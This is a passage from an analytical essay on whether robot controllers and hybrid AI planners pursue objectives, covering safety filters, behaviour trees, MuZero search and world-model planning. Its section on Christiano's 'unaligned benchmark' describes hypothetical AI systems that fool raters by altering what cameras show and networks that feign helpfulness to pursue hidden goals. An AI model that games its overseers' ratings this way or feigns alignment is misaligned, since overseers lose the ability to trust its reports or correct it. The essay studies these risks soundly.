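A gain of 3 corresponds to q = 3. A gain of 2 corresponds to q = 0, where distance from the target doesn't matter and the controller returns the system with the least possible effort. A gain of 1.5 would need q = −0.75, which rewards distance from the target. So gains between 1 and 2 stabilize the system but don't minimize any cost function of this form with q ≥ 0. According to *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024), Kalman showed more generally that some stabilizing rules are not optimal for any meaningful cost function, and determined which rules are optimal for one.

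This restricted kind of optimality indicates whether a controller can tolerate a weakened motor. If a worn motor delivers only half of each push, a controller with k = 3 behaves like one with k = 1.5 and still works, but one with k = 1.5 behaves like one with k = 0.75 and fails. In general, a controller still works after this halving if k is above 2, but not if k is below 2.

The controller u = −kx minimizes (u + kx)² for every gain k, but this objective is trivial because it only restates the controller. Even k = 0.5, which leaves the system unstable, is optimal under it.

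A better reply allows a slightly wider range of costs. If we penalize speed instead of effort, a gain of 1.5 minimizes the total of (x′)² + 0.25x², which is a sensible objective. More generally, any gain k above 1 minimizes the total of (x′)² + (k − 1)²x². For k = 1.5, this cost differs from the strange-looking u² − 0.75x² only by the rate of change of x², whose total depends only on where the system starts and ends. The two costs therefore rank all stabilizing controllers identically, just as two rewards can differ by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and still express the same objective.

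*Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves that, for systems that move in discrete steps, every linear rule that stabilizes the system is optimal for some quadratic cost that is positive whenever the state or the control input is not zero. So if we learn that a linear rule is optimal for such a cost, we learn only that it stabilizes the system.

Engineers sometimes use the inverse problem as a design method. For nonlinear systems with more than a few variables, finding the best rule for a given cost function is practically impossible, so they design a rule that works, then look for a reasonable cost function that it minimizes. *Inverse Optimal Feedback and Gain Margins for Unicycle Stabilization* (2025) does this for a wheeled robot that has to reach a given position and heading. It presents a family of steering rules, each with its own cost function.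 These cost functions are meaningful because they are zero only when the robot is at its target and not moving. But their formulas come from the same function that defines the steering rules, so each objective describes a controller that already exists.

### Stability proofs

An engineer can prove that the feedback rule works without knowing whether it is optimal. In the example, x² changes at the rate

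2xx′ = 2(1 − k)x²

For k above 1, this is negative everywhere except at the target, so x² keeps falling towards zero. Engineers call a function with this property a Lyapunov function. It looks like an objective, but the proof only requires the controller to keep reducing it, not to do so as fast as possible or in any other optimal way, so gains of 1.5 and 3 both satisfy it.

The proof requires the model to be right. If the real system follows x′ = 2x + u, a gain of 1.5 fails. The motor must also be strong enough. If it can't push harder than 1 and the system starts at x = 1.2, then x′ is at least 0.2 whatever the gain, and x grows without limit.

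Finally, the proof assumes that the controller corrects continuously. Suppose a slow computer updates the push only once per second. The gain that minimizes Kalman's cost, k = 3, then fails, because each push overshoots the target and leaves the system 2.4 times as far away on the other side. A gain of k = 1.5 doesn't minimize that cost, but it works well here, leaving only 14% of the distance after a second.

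### Layers and behaviour trees

A robot that does more than one thing needs rules for switching between activities. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) recounts that in the mid-1980s most AI researchers thought a robot's control system should consist of sensing, planning and execution parts. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) instead divided the system into layers by behaviour. The bottom layer keeps the robot from touching objects, the second makes it wander, and the third sends it towards distant places that look reachable. Brooks planned further layers that would build maps and eventually reason about how objects behave.

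Engineers debug the bottom layer thoroughly and then never change it. A higher layer can read the lower layer's data and replace some of its signals, which Brooks called suppression, but the lower layer keeps running. If the higher layer produces nothing in time, the bottom layer still keeps the robot from hitting obstacles. Each layer consists of small finite state machines, programs that are in one of a few named states and change state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. These machines have no shared memory or central control, and some of their messages get lost.

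One of these modules has a natural objective. It treats every point that the robot's sonar detects as a source of repulsion, adds a pull in the desired direction and moves the robot along the sum. Brooks noted that this gives the direction of a minimum-energy path. But the robot as a whole has only a trivial objective, because no function scores the compromises between layers. Brooks wanted robots to handle conflicting goals, such as arriving quickly and saving power, but the outcome depends on how the engineer connects the layers to suppress one another.

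Game programmers developed behaviour trees to organize the same kind of switching, because state machines become hard to extend. Each state in a state machine must contain its own rules for moving to other states, so 20 states can have about 400 such links. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (Ögren and Sprague, 2022) defines a behaviour tree as a controller together with a status, which is "running", "success" or "failure". Trees can be combined either as a sequence, which moves on to its next part only when the previous one has succeeded, or as a fallback, which moves on only when the previous one has failed.

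One example is a robot that has to stay in a safe area, stay within range of its charger, carry an object to a given place and return to the charger, in that order of priority. Its behaviour tree keeps rechecking these conditions, starting with the highest priority. If someone pushes the robot out of the safe area while it is reaching for the object, it goes back to the safe area before it continues. ROS, the main open-source platform for robot software, adopted behaviour trees as the main way to customize its navigation software, according to *Behavior Trees in Action* (2020).

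Ögren and Sprague prove that such a robot reaches its goal if each controller finishes its part within some time τ and does not undo what earlier controllers achieved. With N parts, the robot succeeds within Nτ, so four parts of at most 30 seconds each take at most two minutes. In a version for robots that sometimes slip back, each step goes forward with probability p, and the expected number of steps is at most N/pᴺ, or about 29 for ten parts and p = 0.9.

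This decomposition is useful, but it doesn't divide the controller into maximizers. Each part has to make true a condition that we can state in advance, and the proof explains the behaviour of the whole by how the parts fit together. No part has to do its job in the best way. For example, a clumsy gripper and a graceful one both satisfy the theorem if they finish in time and don't drop what the robot is already holding.

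Behaviour trees are used less rigorously in practice than in the theorem. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) remarks that a book covering nearly every aspect of behaviour trees in robotics contains little about formal proof and verification.

### Strict priorities

Suppose a delivery robot always prefers the trip with the lower risk of collision, and prefers the faster trip if the risks are equal. Mathematicians call this ordering lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If risk and time can both vary continuously, no real-valued utility function represents this preference.

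To see why, suppose that some function U did. At each level of risk, a one-minute trip is better than a two-minute trip, so there is a gap between their utilities. Gaps for different risks cannot overlap, because every trip with a lower risk beats every trip with a higher one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every level of risk would have a fraction of its own. But we can list all fractions one after another, while no list can contain every level of risk, because risk varies continuously. There are therefore too few fractions, so U cannot exist.

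If there are finitely many options, we can construct a utility function by ranking them and numbering them from worst to best. A utility function also exists if the first priority comes in steps. For example, if risk is always a multiple of 0.001 and no trip takes more than 60 minutes, we can add 61 minutes to a trip's actual time for each step of risk and prefer the lowest total. The behaviour tree is an even simpler case, because "in the safe area" is either true or false.

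Such a score ranks known outcomes correctly but can fail when outcomes are uncertain. If a collision counts as 6,000 minutes and the robot minimizes its average score, it will accept a 0.5% chance of a collision to save an hour, because the expected penalty is 30 minutes. A larger penalty lowers the risk that the robot accepts but never brings it to zero. A designer who rejects every such trade-off violates the continuity axiom, as the designer of the automated taxi did.

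*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that if one kind of outcome is infinitely bad and the other standard axioms hold, two numbers can replace the usual single reward. The first measures the probability of avoiding disaster, and the second, which matters only when the first is tied, measures how well things go otherwise. As in the usual theory, a finite environment with suitable discounting always has a policy that involves no randomness and is best from every starting state. Budgets don't guarantee such a policy, which is why the forager with a limit on its risk did best by flipping a coin. A robot with strict priorities can therefore still be a maximizer, but of an ordered pair of scores rather than a single score.

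In practice, exact ties are rare. If a robot estimates the risk of each route to many decimal places, time will almost never affect its choice. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals nobody would trade off may be uncommon in practice. A yes-or-no safety condition avoids the need for exact ties, but then passing 10 centimetres from a person is as good as passing a metre away if both count as safe.

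### Safety filters

A safety filter changes the commands of another controller only when it has to. The engineer first chooses a barrier function h, which is positive inside the set of safe states and zero at its edge. For a robot driving towards a wall, h could be the distance to the wall. At each step, the filter allows only commands that keep

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. (It is not a discount factor here.) With γ = 0.2, a robot one metre from the wall must stay at least 0.8 metres away after one step and 0.64 metres after two. Among the allowed commands, the filter picks the one closest to the original.

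*Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (Krstic, 2021) works out a simple example in continuous time. If the main controller commands a speed of 1 metre per second towards a wall, the filter caps the robot's speed in metres per second at its distance from the wall in metres. The robot drives at this speed until it is one metre away, then gradually slows down and never touches the wall.

Such a filter solves an optimization problem many times a second. The objective, which is written in its code, is to change the command as little as possible. This doesn't minimize the filter's total interference, because leaving a command alone now may make much larger corrections necessary later.

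In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) compared three safety filters on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past two obstacles: the standard filter, one that plans 15 steps ahead, and one that uses a neural network to estimate the cost of future corrections. All three kept the quadrotor safe in all 100 tests.

| Filter | Average total correction | Computing time per step |
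|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200.5 | 0.3 ms |
| With learned estimate | 101.3 | 3.3 ms |
| Planning 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 25 ms |

In one test, the original command was safe at the start, so the standard filter left it unchanged. The filter with the learned estimate immediately made a small correction, with a penalty of 0.72. Its total penalty was 93.6, compared with 218.0 for the standard filter. It also kept the robot at least 22 centimetres from the obstacles, compared with 6 for the standard filter.

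Krstic proves that the standard filter is optimal only from moment to moment. Doubling its corrections makes it optimal over unlimited time, for a cost that rewards both safety and staying close to the original command. With doubled corrections, the robot comes to rest half a metre from the wall. But the cost is partly a trivial objective, because it weights each deviation by a number that depends on how large the filter's own correction would be.

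The safety of the filter doesn't depend on any of this. If h is positive now, the rule keeps it positive after the next step, and so after every later step. Engineers call a set invariant if a system inside it can never leave. The proof is an induction, like Christiano's argument about chains of benign agents, but each step of this proof is certain if the assumptions hold.

The first assumption is that the robot starts in a safe state, and the second is that every safe state has at least one allowed command. A careless choice of h can violate the second assumption. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If h is just the distance to an obstacle, it is still positive at 30 metres, even though no command can prevent the crash. Autenrieb and colleagues therefore subtract the approach speed multiplied by 0.6 seconds from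 the distance, so a quadrotor approaching an obstacle at 2 metres per second has to be at least 1.2 metres away.

The filter also needs a model that predicts the next state correctly. The quadrotor model assumes perfect control of thrust, and the filter is given the exact positions of both obstacles. Krstic gives designs for systems with unpredictable disturbances, where the guarantee is weaker. The system may leave the safe set, but only by an amount that depends on the disturbance's strength.

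Barriers can also conflict, for instance when the charger is outside the safe area. Ögren and Sprague handle this by adding constraints in order of priority and stopping before the first one that would leave no allowed command.

Under these assumptions, the proof holds whatever the main controller does, so that controller could be a neural network whose objective nobody knows. The network inside Autenrieb and colleagues' filter is a small example. If its estimates are wrong, the filter may correct more than necessary, but the quadrotor stays in the safe set because the barrier remains a hard constraint. The proof covers only the dangers that h describes, so a filter that prevents collisions will not stop a robot from serving boiling soup to a child.

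### Classical layers in current robots

Some of the newest robots have replaced even the lowest classical layer. In 2022, Ögren and Sprague considered it clear that ordinary feedback control belonged at the bottom of a robot's control system. *Introducing Helix 02*, a January 2026 announcement by the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a neural network that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++ for balance and whole-body movement. Figure trained the network on over 1,000 hours of human motion and with reinforcement learning in simulation.

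Figure's system keeps the layered structure, with three tiers. The lowest is a network with 10 million parameters that runs 1,000 times per second, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. The Decoder also notes that Figure gave no error rates. Error rates matter more for a network of this size than for a simple feedback rule, because engineers cannot prove the network's stability in one line of algebra.

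Other researchers use the classical methods during training. *CBF-RL* (Ames, 2025) describes applying a barrier-function filter while a robot learns and adjusting its reward to favour safe actions. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Running the robot without a filter avoids the filter's tendency to make it overcautious, but also removes the hard constraint. The invariance proof covers only commands that have passed through a filter, so a network that has learned to imitate those commands may still produce an unsafe one in an unfamiliar situation.

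Learned controllers can also run inside a classical structure. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) covers behaviour trees that combine reinforcement-learned and conventional controllers and still guarantee safety and arrival at the goal. One way is to try the learned controller first and keep the conventional one as a fallback. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, with recent work on collision avoidance, compliant mechanisms and control that copes with faults and falls. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci, who runs the robot maker, distinguishes between a machine that is clever on average and one that is safe in the worst case. Training on average reward mainly helps with average performance,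 while barrier functions address worst-case safety.

The oldest safety layer, the emergency stop, is harder to design for a humanoid because a walking robot that loses power falls over. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that industrial teams must define in advance which states an autonomous robot may end up in when someone withdraws its permission to act. Kneeling could be one such state. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. A single branch of a behaviour tree could produce this movement, although the headline attributes it to fear.

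## Hybrid systems that combine learned parts with planning

A planner compares possible actions before it picks one, unlike a behaviour tree, which follows its branches. In a hybrid planner, programmers write the search, and trained networks supply its inputs, such as predictions of where an action leads and scores for the results. A description in terms of maximizers should suit these systems better than most, because one part of the program compares options and takes the best-scoring one. Christiano's scheme for model-free learners did not cover hybrid planners, but in 2018 he described one as the "unaligned benchmark" that he wanted safe AI to match, and explained why a powerful version would be dangerous.

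### The unaligned benchmark

The developers of such a system would train its networks side by side:

| Network | What training pushes it to do | Its job in planning |
|---|---|---|
| Generative model | Give a high probability to the actions and observations that really occurred | Predict what the system would observe after a series of actions |
| Reward model | Predict the scores people give to such series | Score imagined futures |
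| Policy | Predict the best move that the search found | Suggest which actions to examine |
| Value function | Predict the search's estimate of the outcome | Estimate what happens beyond the point where the search stops |

The search is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and mostly explores the branches that look best so far. The generative model predicts events, and the reward model predicts human ratings. So the system contains a real maximizer, but it maximizes the reward model's prediction of how people would rate the events that the generative model predicts.

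### One move in AlphaZero and MuZero

Christiano took the search from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) presents AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which plays equally well without being given the rules.

To choose a move, MuZero first uses a network to convert the current position into a list of numbers, the hidden state. A second network turns the hidden state into a probability for each move (the policy) and an estimate of the result (the value). The program then runs 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari video games. In each one, it walks down the tree of moves it has already examined, always taking the move a with the highest

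Q(a) + 1.25 × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of earlier simulations that tried a, P(a) is the policy's probability for a, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, and N is the total for all moves. The factor 1.25 grows slightly in long searches. When the walk leaves the tree, a third network predicts the reward and the next hidden state, and the second network evaluates that state. The program adds up the predicted rewards and the final value, and updates the averages for every move on the path. After the last simulation, it chooses its move at random, with moves it tried more often being more likely.

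Suppose that after 100 simulations the search has tried move A 80 times, with an average result of 0.50, and move B 20 times, with an average of 0.55. The policy gave A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. The formula gives 0.62 for A and 0.67 for B, so the next simulation tries B. If the search stopped now, the program would probably play A, because it picks moves according to how often the search tried them. With the most random setting that MuZero uses in Atari training, it would play A 80% of the time, and with the least random one more than 99%. So the program doesn't strictly maximize its own estimate of the result, though a longer search would give B a growing share of the tries.

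The learned policy also limits what the search can find. An untried move starts with a value of 0, so if the policy gives it a probability of 0.001, it still scores less than 0.04 after 800 simulations. If the other moves average 0.5, the search never tries it, however good it is. In board games, training adds random noise to these probabilities, so the search may try such moves.

Training adjusts all three networks together to reduce the sum of three errors: those in the predicted rewards, the predicted results, and the policy's predictions of the search's choices. None of these errors measures how well a hidden state describes the real position, so the state can contain whatever helps with the three predictions.

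AlphaZero uses a simulator with the exact rules in place of the third network. When a simulated game ends, AlphaZero uses the true result, while MuZero always uses its network's estimate. This difference helps clarify the disagreement between Turner and his critics about whether AlphaZero aims at winning or only at a learned estimate of who will win. Given unlimited time, this kind of search converges to perfect play in whatever model it uses. In that limit, AlphaZero's target is winning itself, because its model is the real game, while MuZero would find only the best play in its learned model. But 800 simulations from an opening position will rarely reach the end of a game, so AlphaZero's choice of move there depends almost entirely on the learned estimate.

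In Go, MuZero's search with its learned model matched search with a perfect simulator, even at 10 seconds per move, although MuZero had trained with about 0.1 seconds. In Atari games, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which suggests that its policy had already learned most of what search could add.

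### How the benchmark could go wrong

In the first failure Christiano described, every part works as intended. People rate series of actions and predicted observations. Early on, they can judge whether the actions make sense, but as the plans grow more complicated, they can only judge whether the observations look good. A strong search will then find the actions that lead to the best-looking observations, and it is often easier to change what a camera shows than the world itself. For example, a household robot could earn a high rating by leaving its camera pointed at the one tidy corner instead of tidying every room. Raters could instead reward the system for keeping people in control, but Christiano thought this would fail in the same way, because raters can see only whether people appear to be in control.

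The second failure is that the learned policy and value function may encode the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent's network may have done. Human preferences are complicated, so Christiano expected networks to learn a mixture of rules of thumb that correlate with high ratings. A powerful search guided by these rules would then pursue the wrong outcome in an unfamiliar situation. A capable network might also learn to appear helpful in order to achieve its own goals.

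He also warned that the reward model might give a very high score to some bad observations that never came up in training. Developers can ask people to rate those observations, then retrain the model on the ratings. This gets harder if the system can reach those observations only after gaining a lot of control over its surroundings.

Improving the reward model helps with this last risk but not with the first failure, because even a model that predicts human ratings perfectly is predicting ratings of how things appear to people.

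### Accurate predictions and good decisions

Existing hybrid planners are too weak to deceive their raters in elaborate ways. A more ordinary problem is that their parts have mismatched objectives. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that developers usually train a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, then use it to maximize a reward that played no role in its training.

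A model that predicts more accurately does not always help its planner earn more reward. In a simulation where a cart balances a pole, researchers started with a trained model whose planner earned a reward of 176. They adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the planner do worse. The reward fell to 98, while the model's predictions became slightly more accurate by the usual measure. The altered model was wrong about a few moments that mattered for balancing the pole.

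A standard theorem does connect prediction to performance, but only loosely. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a learned model's estimate of a policy's discounted return is wrong by at most

1.41γ√ε / (1 − γ)² + 2.83γ√δ / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the model's average divergence from the real environment on the training data, and δ is the largest divergence between the policy and the one that collected the data. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001 nats, the first term alone is 140, although no policy can earn more than 100. The second term is a further problem for a planner, because the point of planning is usually to find something better than the behaviour in the data.

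Total error can also be a poor guide because some errors don't affect the planner's decisions. In a grid world in *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), two models had total errors within 1% of each other, but a planner's success rate was 60 percentage points higher with one than with the other. Errors in features irrelevant to the decision could multiply the total by 14 or more without affecting success.

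A hybrid system can also fail because of the score its planner uses. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied a planner that moves through two rooms joined by a door. It scores an imagined future by the squared distance between the network's representation of that future and its representation of a picture of the goal. This score is an explicit objective, written in a single line of code, and the planner looks for the lowest value. But far from the goal, the score stops rising with distance and then starts to fall, so the planner can lower it by moving farther away. With this score, the planner reached 26% of distant goals.

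Singh then replaced the score with a learned estimate of how many steps apart two pictures are, without retraining the model, and the planner reached 98%. The new estimate was worse than another candidate at judging distance in space, but it added extra distance for crossing the wall. With a second, less accurate model, the planner reached only 34% of distant goals using the same kind of learned score, against 70% using a simpler score, because the learned score was less reliable on the states this model predicted. So the best score depends on the model it is used with. Singh tested already released models, each from a single training run, in one toy environment, so the percentages may not carry over to other tasks.

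Wei and colleagues sort 46 papers on objective mismatch into four families of solutions. One corrects for the difference between the training data and what the planner does. Another derives the model's and the planner's objectives from a single probabilistic problem, and a third trains the model and the planner together as one program. The most common family requires only that the model give the right values for decisions. MuZero belongs to this family and largely avoids the mismatch, but nobody can check its hidden states against the world. An engineer can compare a conventional model's prediction of where a cart will be in a second with where the cart ends up, but MuZero's model need not contain such a prediction.

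### How search selects for error

A planner that picks the plan its model scores highest will, on average, overestimate that plan's value, even if the model has no consistent bias. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0, and each score contains independent noise from a standard normal distribution. The highest score is then about 2.5 on average, and with 10,000 plans it is about 3.9. Researchers call this the optimizer's curse, which *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits to Smith and Winkler (2006). The same thing happens in auctions. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) mentions classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, where the winning bid averaged $10.01.

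Search can still help despite the optimizer's curse. If the true values of the 100 plans vary as much as the noise does, the best-looking plan scores 3.5 on average but is really worth 1.8, about half as much. A plan chosen at random would be worth 0 on average.

Searching longer does harm when a model's scores are much less reliable for some plans than for others. Suppose one familiar plan is worth 1 and the model scores it correctly, while several strange plans are worth 0 and the model scores them with standard normal noise. If the planner compares the familiar plan with one strange plan, it chooses the strange one 16% of the time. With ten strange plans it chooses one of them 82% of the time, and with twenty 97%.

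Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found this pattern in published world models, which predict the future as a network would represent it. Their main planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones around those, and repeats. They carried out its current plan after every round. On a task with a wall between the start and the goal, the results were:

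| Rounds of search | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost fell the whole time. In all 61 cases where Tian and colleagues could compare an earlier plan that worked with a final one that failed, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. Neither the predicted cost nor several measures of how unusual a plan looked reliably distinguished plans that worked from plans that failed. Limiting actions to the range in the training data raised the final success rate only to 52%.

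A better method used a second small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, and penalized plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. This raised success to 76% after 30 rounds. The failing plans on this task exploited a flaw in the training data, where some recorded positions disagreed with the images.

The problem is common but not universal. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven failed 14% to 68% of the problems they had already solved during the search, and the other six failed at most 8%. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) also finds that world models rank plans only roughly in the right order. The median rank correlation between predicted and real costs was 0.53, and averaging 30 candidate plans gave better results than carrying out the model's top-ranked plan.

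MuZero has some protection against this. Its search averages the results of many simulations instead of relying on the single highest one, and it trains on games that the search itself has played. If the search overrates a move, the program will tend to play it, lose, and learn a lower value. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) applies a similar remedy to world models by running the planner's own action sequences in a simulator and training on the results. Christiano's benchmark also includes this remedy, since people rate the sequences that currently look most promising. The remedy works best where mistakes do little harm, as in Go.

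### A language model that directs a robot

Google DeepMind's robots use two trained models, according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). The orchestrator, a language model that can also process images, breaks a request into steps, decides when each step is finished and can search the web. The action model turns each step into movements. When a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator looks up the weather forecast and sends the action model an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage".

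No part of this loop has to score alternative plans. The only statement of the goal is the user's request in ordinary language, and what counts as fulfilling it depends on what the orchestrator learned in training. The system therefore plans in the everyday sense, but it doesn't maximize any objective that an engineer could identify.

The division into parts is still informative, because the developers could trace failures to each of them. They ran the same action model with two different orchestrators:

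| Cause of failure | General model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Specialized model (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ended a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model failed at the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

The action model also failed less often under the better orchestrator, perhaps because it got clearer instructions or easier steps. Its reliability therefore depends on the orchestrator, so a developer cannot measure it once and combine the result with the reliability of any other orchestrator. This matters for the current version, Gemini Robotics ER 2, because it can direct any action model, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2*.

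The newer orchestrator also supervises safety. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how it brings the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close, and introduces a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether it refuses unsafe tool calls. In tests described in Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed only once the area was clear. One network has to both pursue the task and decide when to interrupt it, and no formula specifies which takes priority, whereas a classical safety filter has that priority written into its code. The two approaches can work together, and the 2025 report describes separate low-level systems for avoiding collisions.

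### A robot that searches before it acts

τ0-VLA, a household robot system from August 2026, is much closer to Christiano's benchmark. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *τ0-VLA*, list five trained parts:

| Part | What training pushes it to do |
|---|---|
| Proposal model | Name the next step, and keep a record of what the robot has done |
| World model | Predict the camera image at the end of a step |
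| Value model | Grade a proposed step by comparing it with the correct next step in the data |
| Reflective model | Name the correct next step, given the best plans from the search |
| Low-level policy | Reproduce recorded movements |

If the proposal model is confident, the robot carries out the model's first suggestion. Otherwise, the program gets several suggestions from it, uses the world model to predict the result of each, and uses the value model to score them on five levels from 0.05 ("clearly wrong") to 0.95 ("clearly correct"). The program adds up the scores along each sequence of steps, then keeps and extends the few sequences with the highest totals. The reflective model takes these sequences as input and outputs the step to take, which may be one the search did not examine.

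The code explicitly defines the search's objective as the sum of the grades. But the grades are learned, and they measure agreement with the annotated demonstrations, which is narrower than whether the user will be satisfied. Adding them is also questionable, because a clearly correct step followed by a clearly wrong one totals 1.00, the same as two steps graded 0.5. If the grades were independent probabilities that each step is right, both steps would be right about 5% of the time in the first case and 25% in the second.

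The world model introduces another gap. It learned from pairs of images taken at the start and end of a step, so it shows what the kitchen would look like if the step worked. The search can therefore choose a sensible step that the low-level policy is bad at. Cai and colleagues report that when the robot made milk tea without the search, its remaining failures came while it attached the lid or inserted the straw, which better planning would not directly fix. A world model's predictions can also look realistic and still be wrong. In *MiraBench* (2026), people rated 60.4% of a robot world model's videos as good or excellent for motion, but only 20.9% for making sense overall. Some showed an arm moving smoothly without approaching its target.

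The search still helps. On a book-sorting task with unfamiliar starting arrangements, the first suggestion was right 50.0% of the time. Taking the highest-graded of several suggestions raised this to 57.5%, and the full procedure reached 74.0%. On real robots, successes out of 10 attempts rose from 5 to 7 for making tea, from 6 to 9 for sorting books and from 5 to 7 for tidying a room. Ten attempts per task are too few to measure these gains precisely.

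The larger gain came from looking further ahead and from the reflective model, and the experiment does not separate their effects. If much of the gain came from the reflective model, the system works better because its last part can override the maximizer. Either way, finding the plan with the highest total is not enough to predict the robot's choice.

Some developers combine whole systems instead of parts. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in a simulated robotics competition that sends 14 tasks to an agent based on the language model GPT-6 Astra and the rest to a learned policy. The developers decided which system gets each task, so the assignment followed their objective rather than one inside the program.

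### Vehicles and symbolic planners

Developers of automated vehicles typically build the controller separately from the network that forecasts other road users' movements. Wei and colleagues note that such modules can each pass their own tests but fail when run together.

A programmed safety check does not necessarily prevent this. Suppose a car considers many ways to merge into traffic and rejects any that would leave a gap of less than ten metres. It predicts the gap with a forecaster trained on recordings in which drivers usually brake for a merging car. The forecaster is accurate on average but sometimes overestimates how hard a driver will brake. The more merges the planner considers, the more likely it is to find one where the forecaster overestimates the gap. The code applies the ten-metre rule correctly, but it applies it to the forecast gap, so it can approve a merge that leaves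 too little room. A second sensor that measures the real gap during the merge would help, since its errors would not depend on which merge the planner chose.

Developers can also have a language model write the objective before any search starts. The survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes AutoTAMP, which translates a request into a formal specification for a symbolic planner that checks whether the task is feasible. For "bring me the tea without spilling it", the specification might require that the cup end up on the table and stay upright on the way. Everything after the translation is ordinary logic, so any plan the planner finds is certain to satisfy the specification if its description of the world is right.

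This system can go wrong in the translation. If the specification only requires the robot to keep the cup upright, the robot could still spill the tea by stopping suddenly. But a person can read the specification and add a speed limit before the robot moves, which nobody can do with the grades in τ0-VLA.

### Where search puts the ambiguity

Explicit search makes it much clearer which quantity the program compares. Engineers can replace that quantity and watch the behaviour change. When Singh gave the planner a new score, the share of distant goals it reached rose from 26% to 98%. Nobody can redirect the CoinRun agent this way without retraining it, because its code has no separate score to replace.

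How much this reveals about the system's target depends on where the score comes from. The rules of chess define a win, so AlphaZero's target is clear wherever its search reaches the end of the game. In Christiano's benchmark and in τ0-VLA, the search maximizes the output of a network, so finding the system's target requires knowing what that network learned to reward. Singh's first planner shows that a formula can also obscure the target. Readers could see from the formula that the planner minimized a squared distance, but not that this distance shrank as the planner moved away from a far-off goal.

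The amount of search also affects how a hybrid system behaves. With very little search, a system like MuZero roughly follows its policy, and with more it increasingly picks the actions it scores highest, even when those scores are wrong. Tian and colleagues' planner used the same model and the same score after 11 rounds as after 30, but on many problems it reached the goal at 11 and ended up on the wrong side of the wall at 30. Developers who test a hybrid planner with little computation therefore can't assume it will behave the same way with more.

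## Tests for whether a system pursues an objective

A hybrid planner's code specifies the score that its search tries to maximize. Most other systems have no such line of code, so researchers must infer whether a system pursues an objective, and which one, from its behaviour or from the activity inside its network.

### A score for goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, uses this idea to measure how goal-directed a system is with respect to a utility function. The measure is how well we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming that it optimizes that function.

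Real systems make mistakes, so the method allows for every level of competence. For each average utility that a system could reach, it takes the most random policy that reaches it. With a single decision, this policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the option)

At β = 0 the policy chooses at random, and at a high β it almost always takes the best option. The analyst finds the β whose policy best predicts the system's behaviour. The score is the average log-probability that this policy gives to the system's actual choices, minus the average log-probability that random guessing gives them.

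Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. Let the utility be 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if not. The predicted chance of moving towards the cheese is then e^β/(e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = log 2. The average log-probability is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

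Random guessing gives log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the score is 0.19. We can read the score as a measure of evidence. If the mouse gets the cheese in 16 runs out of 20, that record is about 47 times as likely under the cheese hypothesis as under random guessing.

The same calculation for other mice shows what the score picks up:

| Mouse | Score for getting the cheese | Score for being on the left |
|---|---|---|
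| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

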